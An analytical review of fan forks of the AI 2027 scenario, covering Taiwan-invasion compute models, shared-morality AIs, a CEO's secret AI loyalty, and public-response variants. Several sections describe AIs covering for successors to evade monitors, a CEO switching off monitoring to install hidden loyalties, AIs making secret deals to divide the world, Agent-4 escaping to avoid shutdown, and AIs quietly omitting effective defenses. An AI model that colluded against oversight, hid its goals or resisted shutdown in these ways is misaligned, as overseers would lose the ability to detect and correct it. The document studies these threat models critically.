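The square root means that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. Krym bases this on a remark in AI 2027 that making algorithmic progress four times faster roughly doubles overall progress, although that remark isn't about adding compute. Krym also runs a version without the square root, in which research speeds up in proportion to compute. This may fit better once AIs do the research, since more compute can then run more AI researchers.

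The inputs vary in quality:

- OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold. These rates come from AI 2027's compute forecast, but Krym extends them beyond the period it covers.
- After the invasion, OpenBrain's new chips arrive 18 times more slowly. This is Krym's guess. The post gives a range of 12 to 18, and the code uses the worst figure for America.
- Mergers multiply each company's compute by 2.5. The American multiple is AI 2027's own, but there it comes in late 2027. Krym has OpenBrain merge with its rivals at the moment of the invasion and DeepCent with its rivals in May 2026.
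- China steals Agent-2 in January 2027, a month earlier than in AI 2027, which brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain.
- The invasion comes in March 2026 because Krym supposes that China notices American weakness in September 2025 and needs six months to prepare, as Russia seemed to before it invaded Ukraine.

Krym also asked ChatGPT how much compute each country could produce without Taiwan. ChatGPT's ranges for the two countries overlapped, and it put the chance that China would have at least twice as much as the United States at 5–15%. Krym suspected that ChatGPT overrated America. The published code doesn't use these guesses.

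The table below follows the code through one case, a March 2026 invasion in the version where research speeds up in proportion to compute and China makes all its own chips. Compute is in units of 10²⁶ operations a month, and the finish line is 1,000 units of total work.

| | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in May 2025 | 6.4 | 0.72 |
| Compute in March 2026, after OpenBrain's merger | 44 | 2.8 |
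| Compute in January 2027 | 48 | 26 |
| Total work by January 2027 | 562 | 141, which the theft raises to 562 |
| Further months to reach 1,000 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

OpenBrain reaches that point in September 2027, less than three weeks before DeepCent. The merger greatly increases OpenBrain's compute in March 2026, but after that it hardly grows, while DeepCent's increases almost tenfold in ten months. The theft then erases all the gains from OpenBrain's head start.

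Krym later admitted that assuming China uses only chips it makes itself was biased, and varied the share that comes from abroad. The next table shows the American lead in months, first as Krym reported it and then from a rerun of the same steps. The published code covers only the first row, so for the other rows the rerun cuts China's chip production by the given share, starting in the month of the invasion.

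| Share of China's chips from abroad | In proportion to compute: Krym | Rerun | Square root of compute: Krym | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost no lead | 0.6 | 3 | China leads by 0.7 |
| Half | 4 | 4 | Close to 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | Not given | 13 | 9 | 9 |

Most of Krym's figures are correct, but the first row of the square-root version gives America a three-month lead when DeepCent actually finishes first. Krym probably left out the theft there, because without it the code gives America a lead of 3.3 months. It would also be odd if China lost half its chips and America's lead stayed the same. The post's other headline figure, an eight-month lead if the invasion comes in November 2026, looks too high, since the code gives about three months.

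The first row is also the least realistic. In AI 2027, smuggled chips make up 30% of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026, and legal imports make up another 17%. The rest comes from Huawei, which depended on TSMC for its advanced wafers, according to the AI Futures Project. The rows for 50% to 90% are therefore more useful, and they show an American lead of two to thirteen months.

DeepCent's growth is too fast as well. In AI 2027, China's total AI compute doubles in the year to mid-2026. If DeepCent had half of that total in May 2026 and kept growing fivefold a year while the total kept doubling, it would have every AI chip in the country by about February 2027. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. If its growth slowed to a doubling every year from January 2027, the American lead in the worked example would be about three and a half months instead of less than three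 weeks.

### Why a short lead rules out the Slowdown ending

AI 2027's Slowdown ending starts with a lead of only two months, so a short lead can't be fatal by itself. After OpenBrain goes back to a weaker AI, it pulls ahead again because it can use its American rivals' compute, while TSMC keeps delivering chips.

In Krym's version, OpenBrain has already used that reserve. It took over its rivals' compute in March 2026 to make up for the lost chips, and few new chips are arriving. In AI 2027, slowing down delays OpenBrain by about three or four months, judging by when equally capable AIs appear in the two endings. Krym thinks the delay would be about 13 months after an invasion, so OpenBrain would have a safe AI of that level in November 2028 at the earliest. America has a lead that long in only one case in the table. The committee would know this when it voted and would be much more tempted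 to keep Agent-4 running.

Krym calls the Slowdown ending "outright impossible" after a March 2026 invasion, at least in the version where research speeds up in proportion to compute. That claim is too strong because the result depends heavily on China's imports. If China got 90% of its chips from abroad and the delay were closer to four months than thirteen, OpenBrain could still slow down and stay ahead.

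The American lead also matters when the AIs bargain. In the Slowdown ending, China's misaligned AI settles for some distant resources because it is less capable and has less compute, but with equal compute it could ask for far more. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum post, wanted the AI Futures Project to revise its compute forecast for this reason. If America lost Taiwan and the two countries ended up evenly matched, neither company would have a lead to give up when it found its AI misaligned.

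Krym sees three ways for humanity to survive such a war. The AIs might turn out to have tolerable goals. Both countries might slow down together, as in the events that lead to Ånestrand's two half-worlds. Or one country might slow down alone and end up with a weaker but aligned AI that restrains the stronger one.

### What had happened by December 2026

China hasn't invaded Taiwan. Both of Krym's dates have passed, and Yitz's "late 2026" is nearly over. Yitz was right that the trade war would get worse at first, but in May 2025 the two countries agreed to lower their tariffs for 90 days. There was no depression, and AI companies didn't run out of money. In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, roughly 2% of the country's GDP.

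Neither writer was predicting these events. Yitz said that the timeline wasn't the most likely one, and Krym was working out the consequences of a war. But both forks' starting points are now out of date. In Yitz's fork, the United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips in early 2026. OpenBrain's real counterparts have kept receiving those chips, so if China invaded Taiwan in 2027, the United States would have more compute than it does in the fork.

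AI 2027 itself did better on the balance between the countries. It put China's share of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 at 12%, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* quotes an estimate of 11.5% from the research group Epoch AI. That estimate is in gigawatts, so it may overstate China's share if Chinese chips do less computation for the same power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* measured compute in operations instead and estimated that America had ten times as much as China, with the gap growing.

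The gap between the models is smaller than such a ratio might suggest. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that China's top models were "several months or more" behind. A month later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described the Chinese labs as close behind but suggested that America could build a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those labs and wants America to stay ahead, so it isn't neutral. In December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones.

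All of this fits the six-month lead that AI 2027 describes for mid-2026, but release dates are a poor measure of the lead that matters in the story. That lead depends on whose unreleased AI does better research, which outsiders can't measure. The AI Futures Project pointed out that DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, but that OpenAI had probably had something as good for months by then. American companies still keep their strongest models in-house.

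China doesn't seem to have pooled its compute on schedule. In AI 2027, the government starts merging AI research in mid-2026, and in Krym's code, DeepCent merges with its rivals in May. Chan described separate companies, with startups short of both chips and capital. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on a big AI conference in China, also describes compute as scarce there and says the shortage limits safety testing, among other things. One response to the shortage is Huawei's new cluster, which links up to 8,192 chips into a single system.

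*Why America Wins* implies that if China hasn't pooled its chips, the American lead should be larger than in the story. Either the lead is larger inside the companies, or ideas are leaking to China quickly enough to make up for much of its hardware shortage. A fork writer has to choose between these explanations, because a lead kept small by leaks could grow suddenly if the American companies tightened their security.

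### Changing the balance without an early invasion

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would have to come early to change AI 2027 much. OpenBrain's compute grows by about 11% a month, so if chips from Taiwan stopped arriving at the time of the October 2027 vote, OpenBrain would have about a quarter less compute than planned by January 2028. In the Race ending, humans have probably lost control by then.

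Stricter chip controls are a better starting point for a fork that leads to war. The AI Futures Project recommended them as the surest way to keep America ahead, but by limiting the chips China can buy from Taiwan, they also reduce what China would lose by attacking it. Lawfare describes the old idea of a "silicon shield", that China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needed. In AI 2027, Washington tightens its controls in August 2027, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China does not act against Taiwan in either ending, but a fork could branch here by having the hawks win the argument.

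The United States and China could also tie without a war if the scenario took place later. According to *Europe 2031*, the AI Futures Project expects China's share of the world's AI compute to approach 16% by the end of the decade, while America's falls slightly to 84%. Despite this gap, if China pooled all of its compute and the leading American company had the 15–20% that *Why America Wins* expects for 2027, the two projects would be about equal. *Why America Wins* also warns that America's lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the chip controls are weakly enforced.

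Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, now has a median of mid-2030 for the automated coder, so a race between equals is close to the default for him. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues write in *AI 2040* that they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. In a fork that moved AI 2027 to 2030 and kept its other assumptions, DeepCent would be level with OpenBrain when the committee voted, and China's leaders would face the same decision about their own AI.

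## Changing what the AI wants or whom it obeys

Krym's Taiwan calculations addressed whether OpenBrain could risk slowing down after discovering that Agent-4 is misaligned. In Krym's own fork, *AI 202X*, OpenBrain never discovers this, because the models that are supposed to check one another have the same goals. In Kastner's fork, nobody discovers that Agent-4 secretly works for OpenBrain's CEO. Both writers changed the AI's goals, which are among the least certain parts of AI 2027.

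### Why Agent-4 could have wanted something else

In a note beside the story, the AI Futures Project writes that there is "no consensus in the literature" on what goals early human-level AIs would have. It gives Agent-4 specific goals anyway to make the scenario concrete.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) groups the goals an AI like Agent-3 might end up with into six categories. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each guessed how likely each category was to play a prominent part in the AI's behavior.

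| What Agent-3 might care about | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written rules in the Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting high scores in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that usually help it score well, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

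The percentages add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once. Dividing each column's total by 100 gives the number of groups that author expects to matter, which is about two and a half for all three. They disagree about which groups, though. Kokotajlo puts the chance that Agent-3 would care about its scores at 50%, and Larsen puts it at 5%.

All three also think it is at least 80% likely that the AI would have different goals in different situations. For example, it might obey the Spec wherever the Spec is explicit and otherwise do whatever earns a high score.

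Kokotajlo describes an experiment that shows why good results in training can't establish which goal an AI has learned. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always putting the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they moved it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top right corner. In training, going to the corner and getting the cheese had earned the same score, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score which of the two the network had learned.

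Lifland told Filan that the team had met a few times to work out what each model wanted and why. They made the AIs misaligned mainly because misalignment was the median view on the team when they started. In the version they settled on, Agent-4 begins with competing drives, reflects on them as a philosopher might, and ends up valuing knowledge and influence for their own sake. Krym's models also reflect on their situation, but they arrive at a moral code.

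A fork writer can therefore pick almost any of the six groups without contradicting the evidence. The harder task is working out how the new goals change the plot, especially whether OpenBrain would still catch its AI.

### Models that share a moral outlook

Krym posted *AI 202X* in July 2025. In this fork, OpenBrain's models are called Angels, and Angel-3 fills the role that Agent-4 has in AI 2027.

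The idea came from the Slowdown ending, in which the government gets its revenue from taxing AI companies and nobody needs most people's work. In AI 2027, AIs forecast as well as human professionals by May 2026. Krym reasons that such an AI would foresee where its work was leading and notice that this outcome contradicts the Spec or what the company's leaders say.

The Angels reject two futures. In the Deep Utopia, people live on a guaranteed income and are endlessly entertained. In the Deep Dystopia, AIs do all the work while a few people nominally control everything. The Angels want to help people in ways that leave them capable, for instance by teaching them and protecting them from each other.

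In AI 2027, Agent-3 exposes Agent-4 because it isn't itself plotting. If it shared Agent-4's goals, it would have a reason to keep quiet, and the human staff could hardly replace it, since they need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. In Krym's fork, models from Angel-2 onward would cover for their successors.

Angel-3 also gives the researchers a tool for reading models' thoughts, and it doesn't have to rig the results. The tool flags any model that plans to destroy humanity or bring about either of the two futures the Angels reject. The Angels plan none of these, so they pass. The best idea in the fork is that an unrigged test can miss a misaligned AI if it checks for the wrong kind of misalignment.

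Shared goals would make detection less likely but not impossible, because OpenBrain also has its deception probes. Suppose Agent-3's tests alone would convince the safety team half the time, and the probes alone 30% of the time. If the two are independent, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in 65% of cases when Agent-3 is honest and in 30% when it isn't. To avoid ever being caught, the Angels have to control the probes as well.

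The early models are a bigger problem for Krym because AI 2027's models reason in English until Agent-3. A writer who wants Angel-2 to conspire needs to explain why nobody reads its plans.

However, it wasn't safe to assume that OpenBrain would catch Agent-4 in the first place. According to Krym, even AI 2027's authors have doubts about this.

### Where Krym relies on assertion and on chatbots

The fork depends on the successive models agreeing with each other. Krym expects them to agree because, in his view, any system of minds tends toward one of two outlooks. A "colonialist" AI is ready to take over the world and get rid of unneeded humans, whereas an "anticolonialist" one refuses to. Krym argued for this in an earlier post but only asserts it in the fork.

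Kokotajlo lists moral reasoning, and the idea that all smart minds converge on one true morality, among the possible sources of an AI's goals, but puts both in a "something else" group with habits picked up from science fiction and anything the authors didn't think of. The 50–90% they give the whole group is therefore little support for a shared morality.

He also gives a reason to doubt it. Two friends with nearly the same values can disagree strongly about strange thought experiments in a philosophy class, and either might have answered differently after watching a different film the night before. If AIs reason about morality this way, Angel-3 could easily end up at odds with Angel-2.

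Krym's account of how the Angels form their views relies heavily on chatbots. The claim is that the training data and the rules that companies write for their models lean left, and that an AI would have to shed this bias to become a superhuman forecaster. It would then distrust ideas such as a universal basic income until it had done its own research. Krym put several questions to the chatbots of mid-2025:

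- DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, compared two possible replies to a drug user, one of which OpenAI's published rules reject as too judgmental. Asked in English, it criticized that reply. Asked in Russian, it approved of it.
- ChatGPT reported mixed results from basic income experiments when it could search the internet, and only benefits when it couldn't.
- DeepSeek put the chance of an American civil war before December 2026 at 10–15% in English and 35–40% in Russian.

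These answers suggest that a chatbot's opinions depended on the language of the question and on whether it could look things up. This is some evidence of bias in the training data, but it also counts against the fork's main assumption, since a model whose opinions change with the language doesn't yet have an outlook to share with its successor. Krym seems aware of this and suggests watching whether later versions of DeepSeek develop a worldview. Kokotajlo's document also has a table of chatbots' guesses about AI goals, which the authors collected for fun and say they don't take seriously.

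### AIs that check one another

Krym's route to a slowdown starts with a merger of the American companies. The government could keep every company's AI running and have the AIs check each other's work, instead of giving the trailing companies' compute to OpenBrain. Krym calls this joint project the Walpurgisnacht, after the night when witches gather in German folklore.

Some of these AIs would be like the Angels, some would favor one of the other two futures, and some would care nothing for humans. Once people catch one company's AI, that company has to start again with a model whose reasoning humans can read. Having lost the race, it lobbies for everyone else to slow down too, and for a place in the joint project. There it persuades the humans to insist on a common successor whose reasoning is also readable. The hostile AIs can no longer secretly give the successor their own goals, and the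 other AIs have no reason to let the hostile ones escape. The Oversight Committee then decides which future the successor should work toward.

More AIs should mean more chances of exposure. If three rival AIs each have an independent, even chance of being willing to report OpenBrain's AI, the chance that at least one is willing is seven in eight. But if most minds tend toward one of two outlooks, AIs from different companies will often make the same choice, and the extra checks will be worth much less.

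Even AIs that disagree might prefer a secret deal to letting humans decide. In Krym's example, humans are equally likely to choose each of three futures. The Angels value their own future at 100, the other two at 0, and a world divided among all three at 66. Letting humans choose is worth only 33 to them on average, so they would rather divide the world. They would go to the humans only if they thought the humans were more than 66% likely to choose their future. As a safeguard, Krym has people able to read every message the AIs in the joint project send each other. Even so, evidence from a rival AI might not be enough. In Veld's fork, the human scientists couldn't tell whether to believe Elara-3.

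In Krym's main storyline, nobody triggers any of this. Angel-3 builds Angel-5 to share its morals, and Angel-5 gains influence in Washington by being useful. It makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, and together they design Consensus-1. In the 2030s, Consensus-1 agrees to ship resources from Mars to Earth and uses the agreement to build a colony that humans can't destroy. The Angels then stop doing most of humanity's work. People keep their AI teachers and administrators, but they lose the most advanced apps and the designs for the robot economy, which the Angels had kept on OpenBrain's computers.

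Almost nobody dies, but people have permanently lost control, since the colony could attack Earth and humans couldn't retaliate. Krym calls the result a "takeover equivalent". He warns that the scenario's more hopeful lessons hold only if the takeoff isn't vastly faster than in AI 2027.

### An obedient AI and a power-hungry CEO

The Angels rebel partly to prevent a future in which a few people own everything, and Kastner's fork leads to such a future. The story, from the AI Futures Project's blog, draws heavily on Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

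Kastner keeps AI 2027's dates and takeoff but expects the story to work similarly at other speeds. It does need four conditions:

1. OpenBrain solves alignment in time, so its AIs get the goals their trainers mean them to have.
2. Checking an AI's goals remains harder than setting them, so nobody notices a coup.
3. One company and one country are well ahead.
4. The CEO is hungry for power.

Kastner admits that the first two conditions are in tension, because it is hard to be sure of giving an AI the right goals if you can't check them. Belief in both is apparently common inside the leading AI companies, while safety researchers are more doubtful about the first.

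The CEO then gains control in stages:

- July 2027: He expects the government to take over or sideline OpenBrain. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether he could make the company's AIs secretly loyal to him.
- August 2027: AI 2027's hunt for Chinese spies gives him a pretext for getting more access and switching off some of the monitoring. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain OpenBrain's models.
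- Late 2027: The president sets up the Oversight Committee and takes away the CEO's special access, but by then Agent-4 already serves him. It talks other committee members out of their own power grabs and passes the loyalty on to Agent-5.
- Early 2028: The government merges the American AI projects under OpenBrain. Suspicious rivals have their own AIs inspect Agent-5, which is clever enough to pass, and officials put the rivals' doubts down to envy.
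- Late 2028: Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the military. It also runs or writes most social media algorithms, which it uses to promote the CEO, and one of his allies wins the presidential election.

After that, the CEO gradually replaces the president's advisers with his own people. China negotiates with the CEO first, and the two presidents meet only to shake hands. Kastner considered ending with a military coup, but decided that an AI powerful enough for that could also manage a quieter takeover.

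The team's 2–20% estimate for a CEO becoming dictator would fall to 1–10% overall if there were a 50% chance of an AI takeover. The estimate covers every way a CEO might take power, and Kastner considers this story only one of a few that are about equally likely.

### Would it work?

One commenter on a forum copy of the scenario doubted that such subtle help could make anyone dictator. The commenter guessed that it might multiply the CEO's odds by ten at most. If he starts with a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, a tenfold increase in his odds would give him about a 9% chance. He would need a 99-fold increase to reach 50%. The commenter compared Agent-5's position to TikTok's and doubted that TikTok could ever have put a strongly pro-Chinese candidate in power.

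Another commenter answered that Agent-5 is a collective of millions, so being as good at politics as the best humans might be enough. The first commenter changed their mind, and put the plan's chance of success above 50%, only after someone pointed out that Agent-5 is wildly superhuman at politics by December 2027 in AI 2027. Kastner's plot therefore probably depends more on the fast takeoff than Kastner suggests. In a slower takeoff, the CEO might spend years with an AI that is merely very good at politics, and others would have more time to notice the plan.

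Kastner's third condition has also become less likely. Lifland told Filan that he now expects several American companies to be close together in the AI race, and that this makes it harder for one person to take over because more than one group controls a powerful AI. But he thinks a company favored by the government could probably crush the others even if their AIs were nearly as good.

The most serious objection is that a secret loyalty teaches the AI to scheme. Agent-4 has to hide from OpenBrain's monitoring to pass the loyalty on to Agent-5. As a commenter pointed out, an AI that can do this for the CEO's goals can do it for any others, and the training may well make it misaligned more generally. Forethought also expects secret loyalties to pass from one generation of AI to the next, and notes that researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.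 These experiments make Kastner's plan more believable, but they also show that the CEO would be relying on an AI that can hide its goals.

### What each fork has to discard

Both forks prevent the crisis of October 2027 by putting Agent-3 on the same side as Agent-4, the model it tests. In Krym's fork, the models agree on morality, while in Kastner's, the CEO corrupts all of OpenBrain's models, including the ones that monitor the others.

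| Event in AI 2027 | *AI 202X* | Kastner's fork |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3's tests point to Agent-4's sabotage | Discarded | Discarded |
| A whistleblower leaks the memo | Discarded | Discarded |
| The government sets up the Oversight Committee | Needed only if the AIs expose one another | Kept, but for another reason |
| The committee votes on Agent-4 | Discarded | Discarded |
| Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals | Kept, with the Angels' morals | Kept, with loyalty to the CEO |
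| Consensus-1 enforces a deal with China's AI | Kept | Replaced by a deal between the CEO and China |
| AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Discarded | Discarded |

Kastner can keep the committee because the government in AI 2027 has several reasons for creating it. Officials worry about misalignment, job losses, and one private company having so much power. Without the memo, the worry about private power is still reason enough, and in the fork an adviser compares superhuman AI hackers to nuclear weapons. But the committee no longer has any reason to vote on Agent-4, so the branch point between AI 2027's two endings disappears.

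Krym's *AI 202X* begins in September 2025 with an American economic crisis and also considers a war over Taiwan, so it is hard to tell how much of the ending comes from the AIs' morals. Kastner's fork is identical to AI 2027 until July 2027, which makes the effects of its changes easier to identify.

Even so, Kastner made two large changes. In AI 2027, Agent-3 fails to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but in the fork it can give Agent-4 a lasting loyalty within about a month. The second change is the CEO's ambition. To isolate its effect, one would have to compare the fork with a version in which alignment works and the CEO is honest. Astral Codex Ten describes roughly how that version would go, with power passing to a few dozen company leaders and officials who are too divided among themselves to be "crushingly dictatorial". Kastner's CEO makes this group powerless without its members noticing.

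The two forks also differ in how well the AI can conspire. Krym argues that an obedient AI can't easily make plans with rival AIs because it doesn't know in advance what its owners will want. Kastner's Agent-4 hardly has this problem, since the CEO's wish to stay in control is easy to predict.

Nobody seems to have written the obvious fork between the two. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to the CEO would look the same from the outside as one that is using him. In this fork, the CEO would make his move in August 2027, but Agent-3 would be as misaligned as it is in AI 2027. He would switch off the monitors himself and let a misaligned AI retrain its successor. The Race ending would follow without a memo or a vote, and the CEO would still believe he had won.

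## Changing how the public and governments respond

In Kastner's fork, hardly anyone learns what the CEO has done, so the public doesn't react. In AI 2027, by contrast, a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes an uproar. Four texts keep most of AI 2027's technology but change what people do about it: Max Harms's and Vitalik Buterin's critical responses, Shanzson's fork, and the AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040*.

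The uproar matters mostly for the Slowdown ending. If nobody cared about the memo, OpenBrain's leaders would keep using Agent-4 and the story would probably go much like the Race ending. A slowdown requires people in power to take a warning about misalignment seriously enough to give up months of progress.

### Harms and the public that shrugs

Harms's April 2025 commentary for MIRI goes through the scenario period by period. It changes too many things to be a fork, but it describes people's behavior consistently enough that someone else could base a fork on it.

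Harms distrusts stories in which a country "wakes up", as China does in AI 2027's chapter on mid-2026. Individuals sometimes change their minds suddenly, but whole societies rarely do, even after a big event. When ChatGPT came out, most people concluded that AI was probably important and thought no further about it.

| Date | AI 2027 | What Harms expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI research | China keeps pace and doesn't mind being slightly behind |
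| February 2027 | AI becomes the US administration's second priority | Perhaps the Defense Department's, but not Trump's |
| May 2027 | Very few people have access to the newest models | Companies sell models like Agent-2, because they need investors and staff |
| August 2027 | American agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape | Agents try to escape and lie to their operators, and only alignment researchers care |
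| October 2027 | The leaked memo causes an uproar | Serious people call the newspaper story exaggerated |
| 2028 | OpenBrain is unpopular | Most people like AI, and its critics fall silent |

Most people will only see demonstrations of the best models, because running them at full strength will cost thousands of dollars a month. Companies can fake these demonstrations, and others will show how stupid the models are. Other news will also take up people's attention, such as a blockade of Taiwan, which Harms thinks is fairly likely by August 2027.

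In AI 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. Harms concludes that the vast majority still don't take AI seriously, but that is too harsh, because someone who names inflation may be worried about AI too.

In Harms's version, people argue about whether AIs are persons, some have AI partners, and older models ask for rights. The argument spreads to the staff and leaders of the AI companies, and from there into the training data of the next models. People are very excited about AI, but hardly anyone worries about misalignment.

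Harms also expects Agent-4 to have read AI 2027, know that a committee might shut it down, and escape as a precaution. If a scandal leads to a shutdown, Agent-4 campaigns for recognition as a person, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia offer to host it. Veld's Agent-4 did something very similar nine months later.

Harms considers the Race ending the only realistic one. According to the MIRI commentary, neither Trump nor Xi has much reason to take misalignment as seriously as they do in the Slowdown ending, because people's worry about it depends heavily on their prior beliefs. Leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight of the AI they have rather than think of replacing it with a different kind of mind. If one country stopped anyway, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country.

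The claim about leaders matters more to AI 2027 than the claim about the public, because ten people vote on Agent-4 and two of them decide the result. If those two were frightened, public indifference wouldn't prevent a slowdown.

### Buterin and the defenders

In a July 2025 response, Buterin asks whether people could defend themselves with the technology described in AI 2027. The Race ending includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

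Buterin's most detailed example is biology. In the Race ending, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin's defenses are cleaner indoor air, tests that detect infection within hours, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5 respectively, and by a factor of 10 to 20 overall. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

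That is true only near the top of his range. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 leaves one or fewer, so the outbreak dies out, but dividing it by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the outbreak keeps growing. An AI designing a weapon would also aim for something worse than measles.

Buterin doesn't claim that humans would win, but he thinks a good chance of the attack partly failing might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position.

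He expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in computer security, because developers with the same bug-finding AI as the attackers can fix flaws before releasing their software. His evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, is thin because it comes from an AI-generated survey. His point about consistency is better. If a hundred million superintelligent AIs, thinking thousands of times faster than people, can't write software without such flaws, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 portrays it.

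He wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with an AI that is loyal to them, runs on their own device and checks what other AIs tell them. An app in Taiwan already does a simple version of this by checking links and rumors. The big decisions in AI 2027 fall within one election cycle, so it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have such assistants.

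All of this requires that Consensus-1 not control the local authorities in charge of physical security, that it be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once, and that people still want to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied by asking who would build the defenses. Nobody in the Race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. He imagined OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, after which the AIs that would have to develop the defenses would be the ones planning to get rid of humans. They could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would work. He also argued that good defenses wouldn't win a war. France might protect its power grid from hackers but would still face the robot armies of the world's two largest economies.

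Kokotajlo conceded that real events would be messier than the clean attack in AI 2027 and that longer timelines leave more room for defense. He also agreed that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward.

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubted that the AIs could hold back unnoticed. He said OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defenses and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be suspicious, and the staff could train it not to do so again. Kokotajlo replied that experts could also list the ten best safeguards against OpenAI gaining too much power, and OpenAI might well not be using any of them. Yet this causes no scandal, because people don't agree on what it means.

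They also disagreed about how far an aligned AI could fall behind the leader. Kokotajlo fears that one six months behind would lose, and he expects the work of making an AI safe to set a company back more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag is acceptable, because installing equipment all over the world takes years and so does a takeover.

Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that several misaligned AIs could join forces against humans and divide the spoils, as they do in Veld's fork. Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by informing on the others for a reward. Finnveden doubted that humans would offer enough.

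Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raised a simpler objection based on real cases. Some people had already suffered delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version in three to five pages, with one page on defensive work that people could start immediately, one on the branch point, and the rest on events up to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck because nobody could build the loyal assistants before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AIs might already be working against anyone who tried. He also invited Davidson to write a scenario. Neither Buterin nor Davidson seems to have published one.

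Such a fork would have a better chance if it started from Veld's world, in which an aligned AI is close behind the leader. It could also begin with defenses that need no advanced AI, such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps. These exist now, and a city that installed them in 2026 wouldn't need OpenBrain's help in 2029.

### Shanzson and the accidents

Shanzson took up the challenge instead, with a timeline inspired by Buterin's response. It runs alongside the Race ending until early 2028, with a few early differences. Coding agents damage their users' files from mid-2026 onward, and American regulators take little interest. China cares more about controlling its models than about speed. Then the accidents begin:

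- **Early 2028:** A household robot kills someone. OpenBrain recalls its robots, and the Justice Department makes it pause development. A swarm of military drones attacks the wrong target. Congress makes independent safety tests compulsory, and some states ban the most advanced models.
- **Mid-2028:** The government bars robots from homes but allows them in factories. The president lets OpenBrain go back to racing China.
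- **Late 2028:** Mass unemployment leads some countries to ban OpenBrain's models. Zeta, a rival that is losing customers to OpenBrain, secretly releases a virus it developed with a drug company, hoping to slow its competitors down and turn suspicion on them.
- **Early 2029:** A new president takes over OpenBrain's models. China can't find a cure, so it agrees to pause AI in return for American medicines. The pause holds for at least five years.

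Shanzson argues that at least one event on the way to superintelligence would frighten the United States into heavy regulation. But the accidents in the story lead only to new rules and a pause of a few months. The race doesn't stop until after a pandemic and a change of president. This puts the fork closer to Harms's view than Shanzson seems to intend. In Veld's scenario, by contrast, four deaths in a hospital help get a law through Congress.

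A commenter, evidently Kokotajlo, replied to a forum copy of Shanzson's timeline that the story was somewhat plausible until early 2028 and implausible after that. The commenter objected that a misaligned AI isn't "cartoonishly evil", and argued that Agent-4 wants influence and would therefore try to make household robots and self-driving cars as safe as possible, since a killing would bring suspicion and achieve nothing.

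Shanzson answered that someone could tamper with a robot, or retrain it on malicious code, which can make a model behave badly in other ways as well. A robot might also make a fatal mistake while caring for a sick owner. These incidents are much easier to believe, but people would learn from them only that robots can be dangerous, not that Agent-4 is plotting. They would probably respond by regulating robots, as they do in the story.

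The accidents also come too late. By early 2028 in the Race ending, humans have probably lost control, and Agent-5 would be advising the officials who decide how to respond. Shanzson avoids this problem by having Agent-5 unsettle the president with its knowledge of his private life, a clumsy mistake for an AI that is supposed to be superhumanly persuasive. The fork would work better if the accidents happened in the summer of 2027.

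### Plan A and the deal with China

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The scenario branches at the 2028 American presidential election, in which AI may be the most important issue. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the candidates debate a handful of plans and the winner carries out the one they argued for. Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan C is to give up some of America's lead to work on safety. The company Timewell describes Plan B as sabotaging China and Plan S as an indefinite halt. Under Plan A, the president proposes joint regulation to China, and the two countries agree in 2029.

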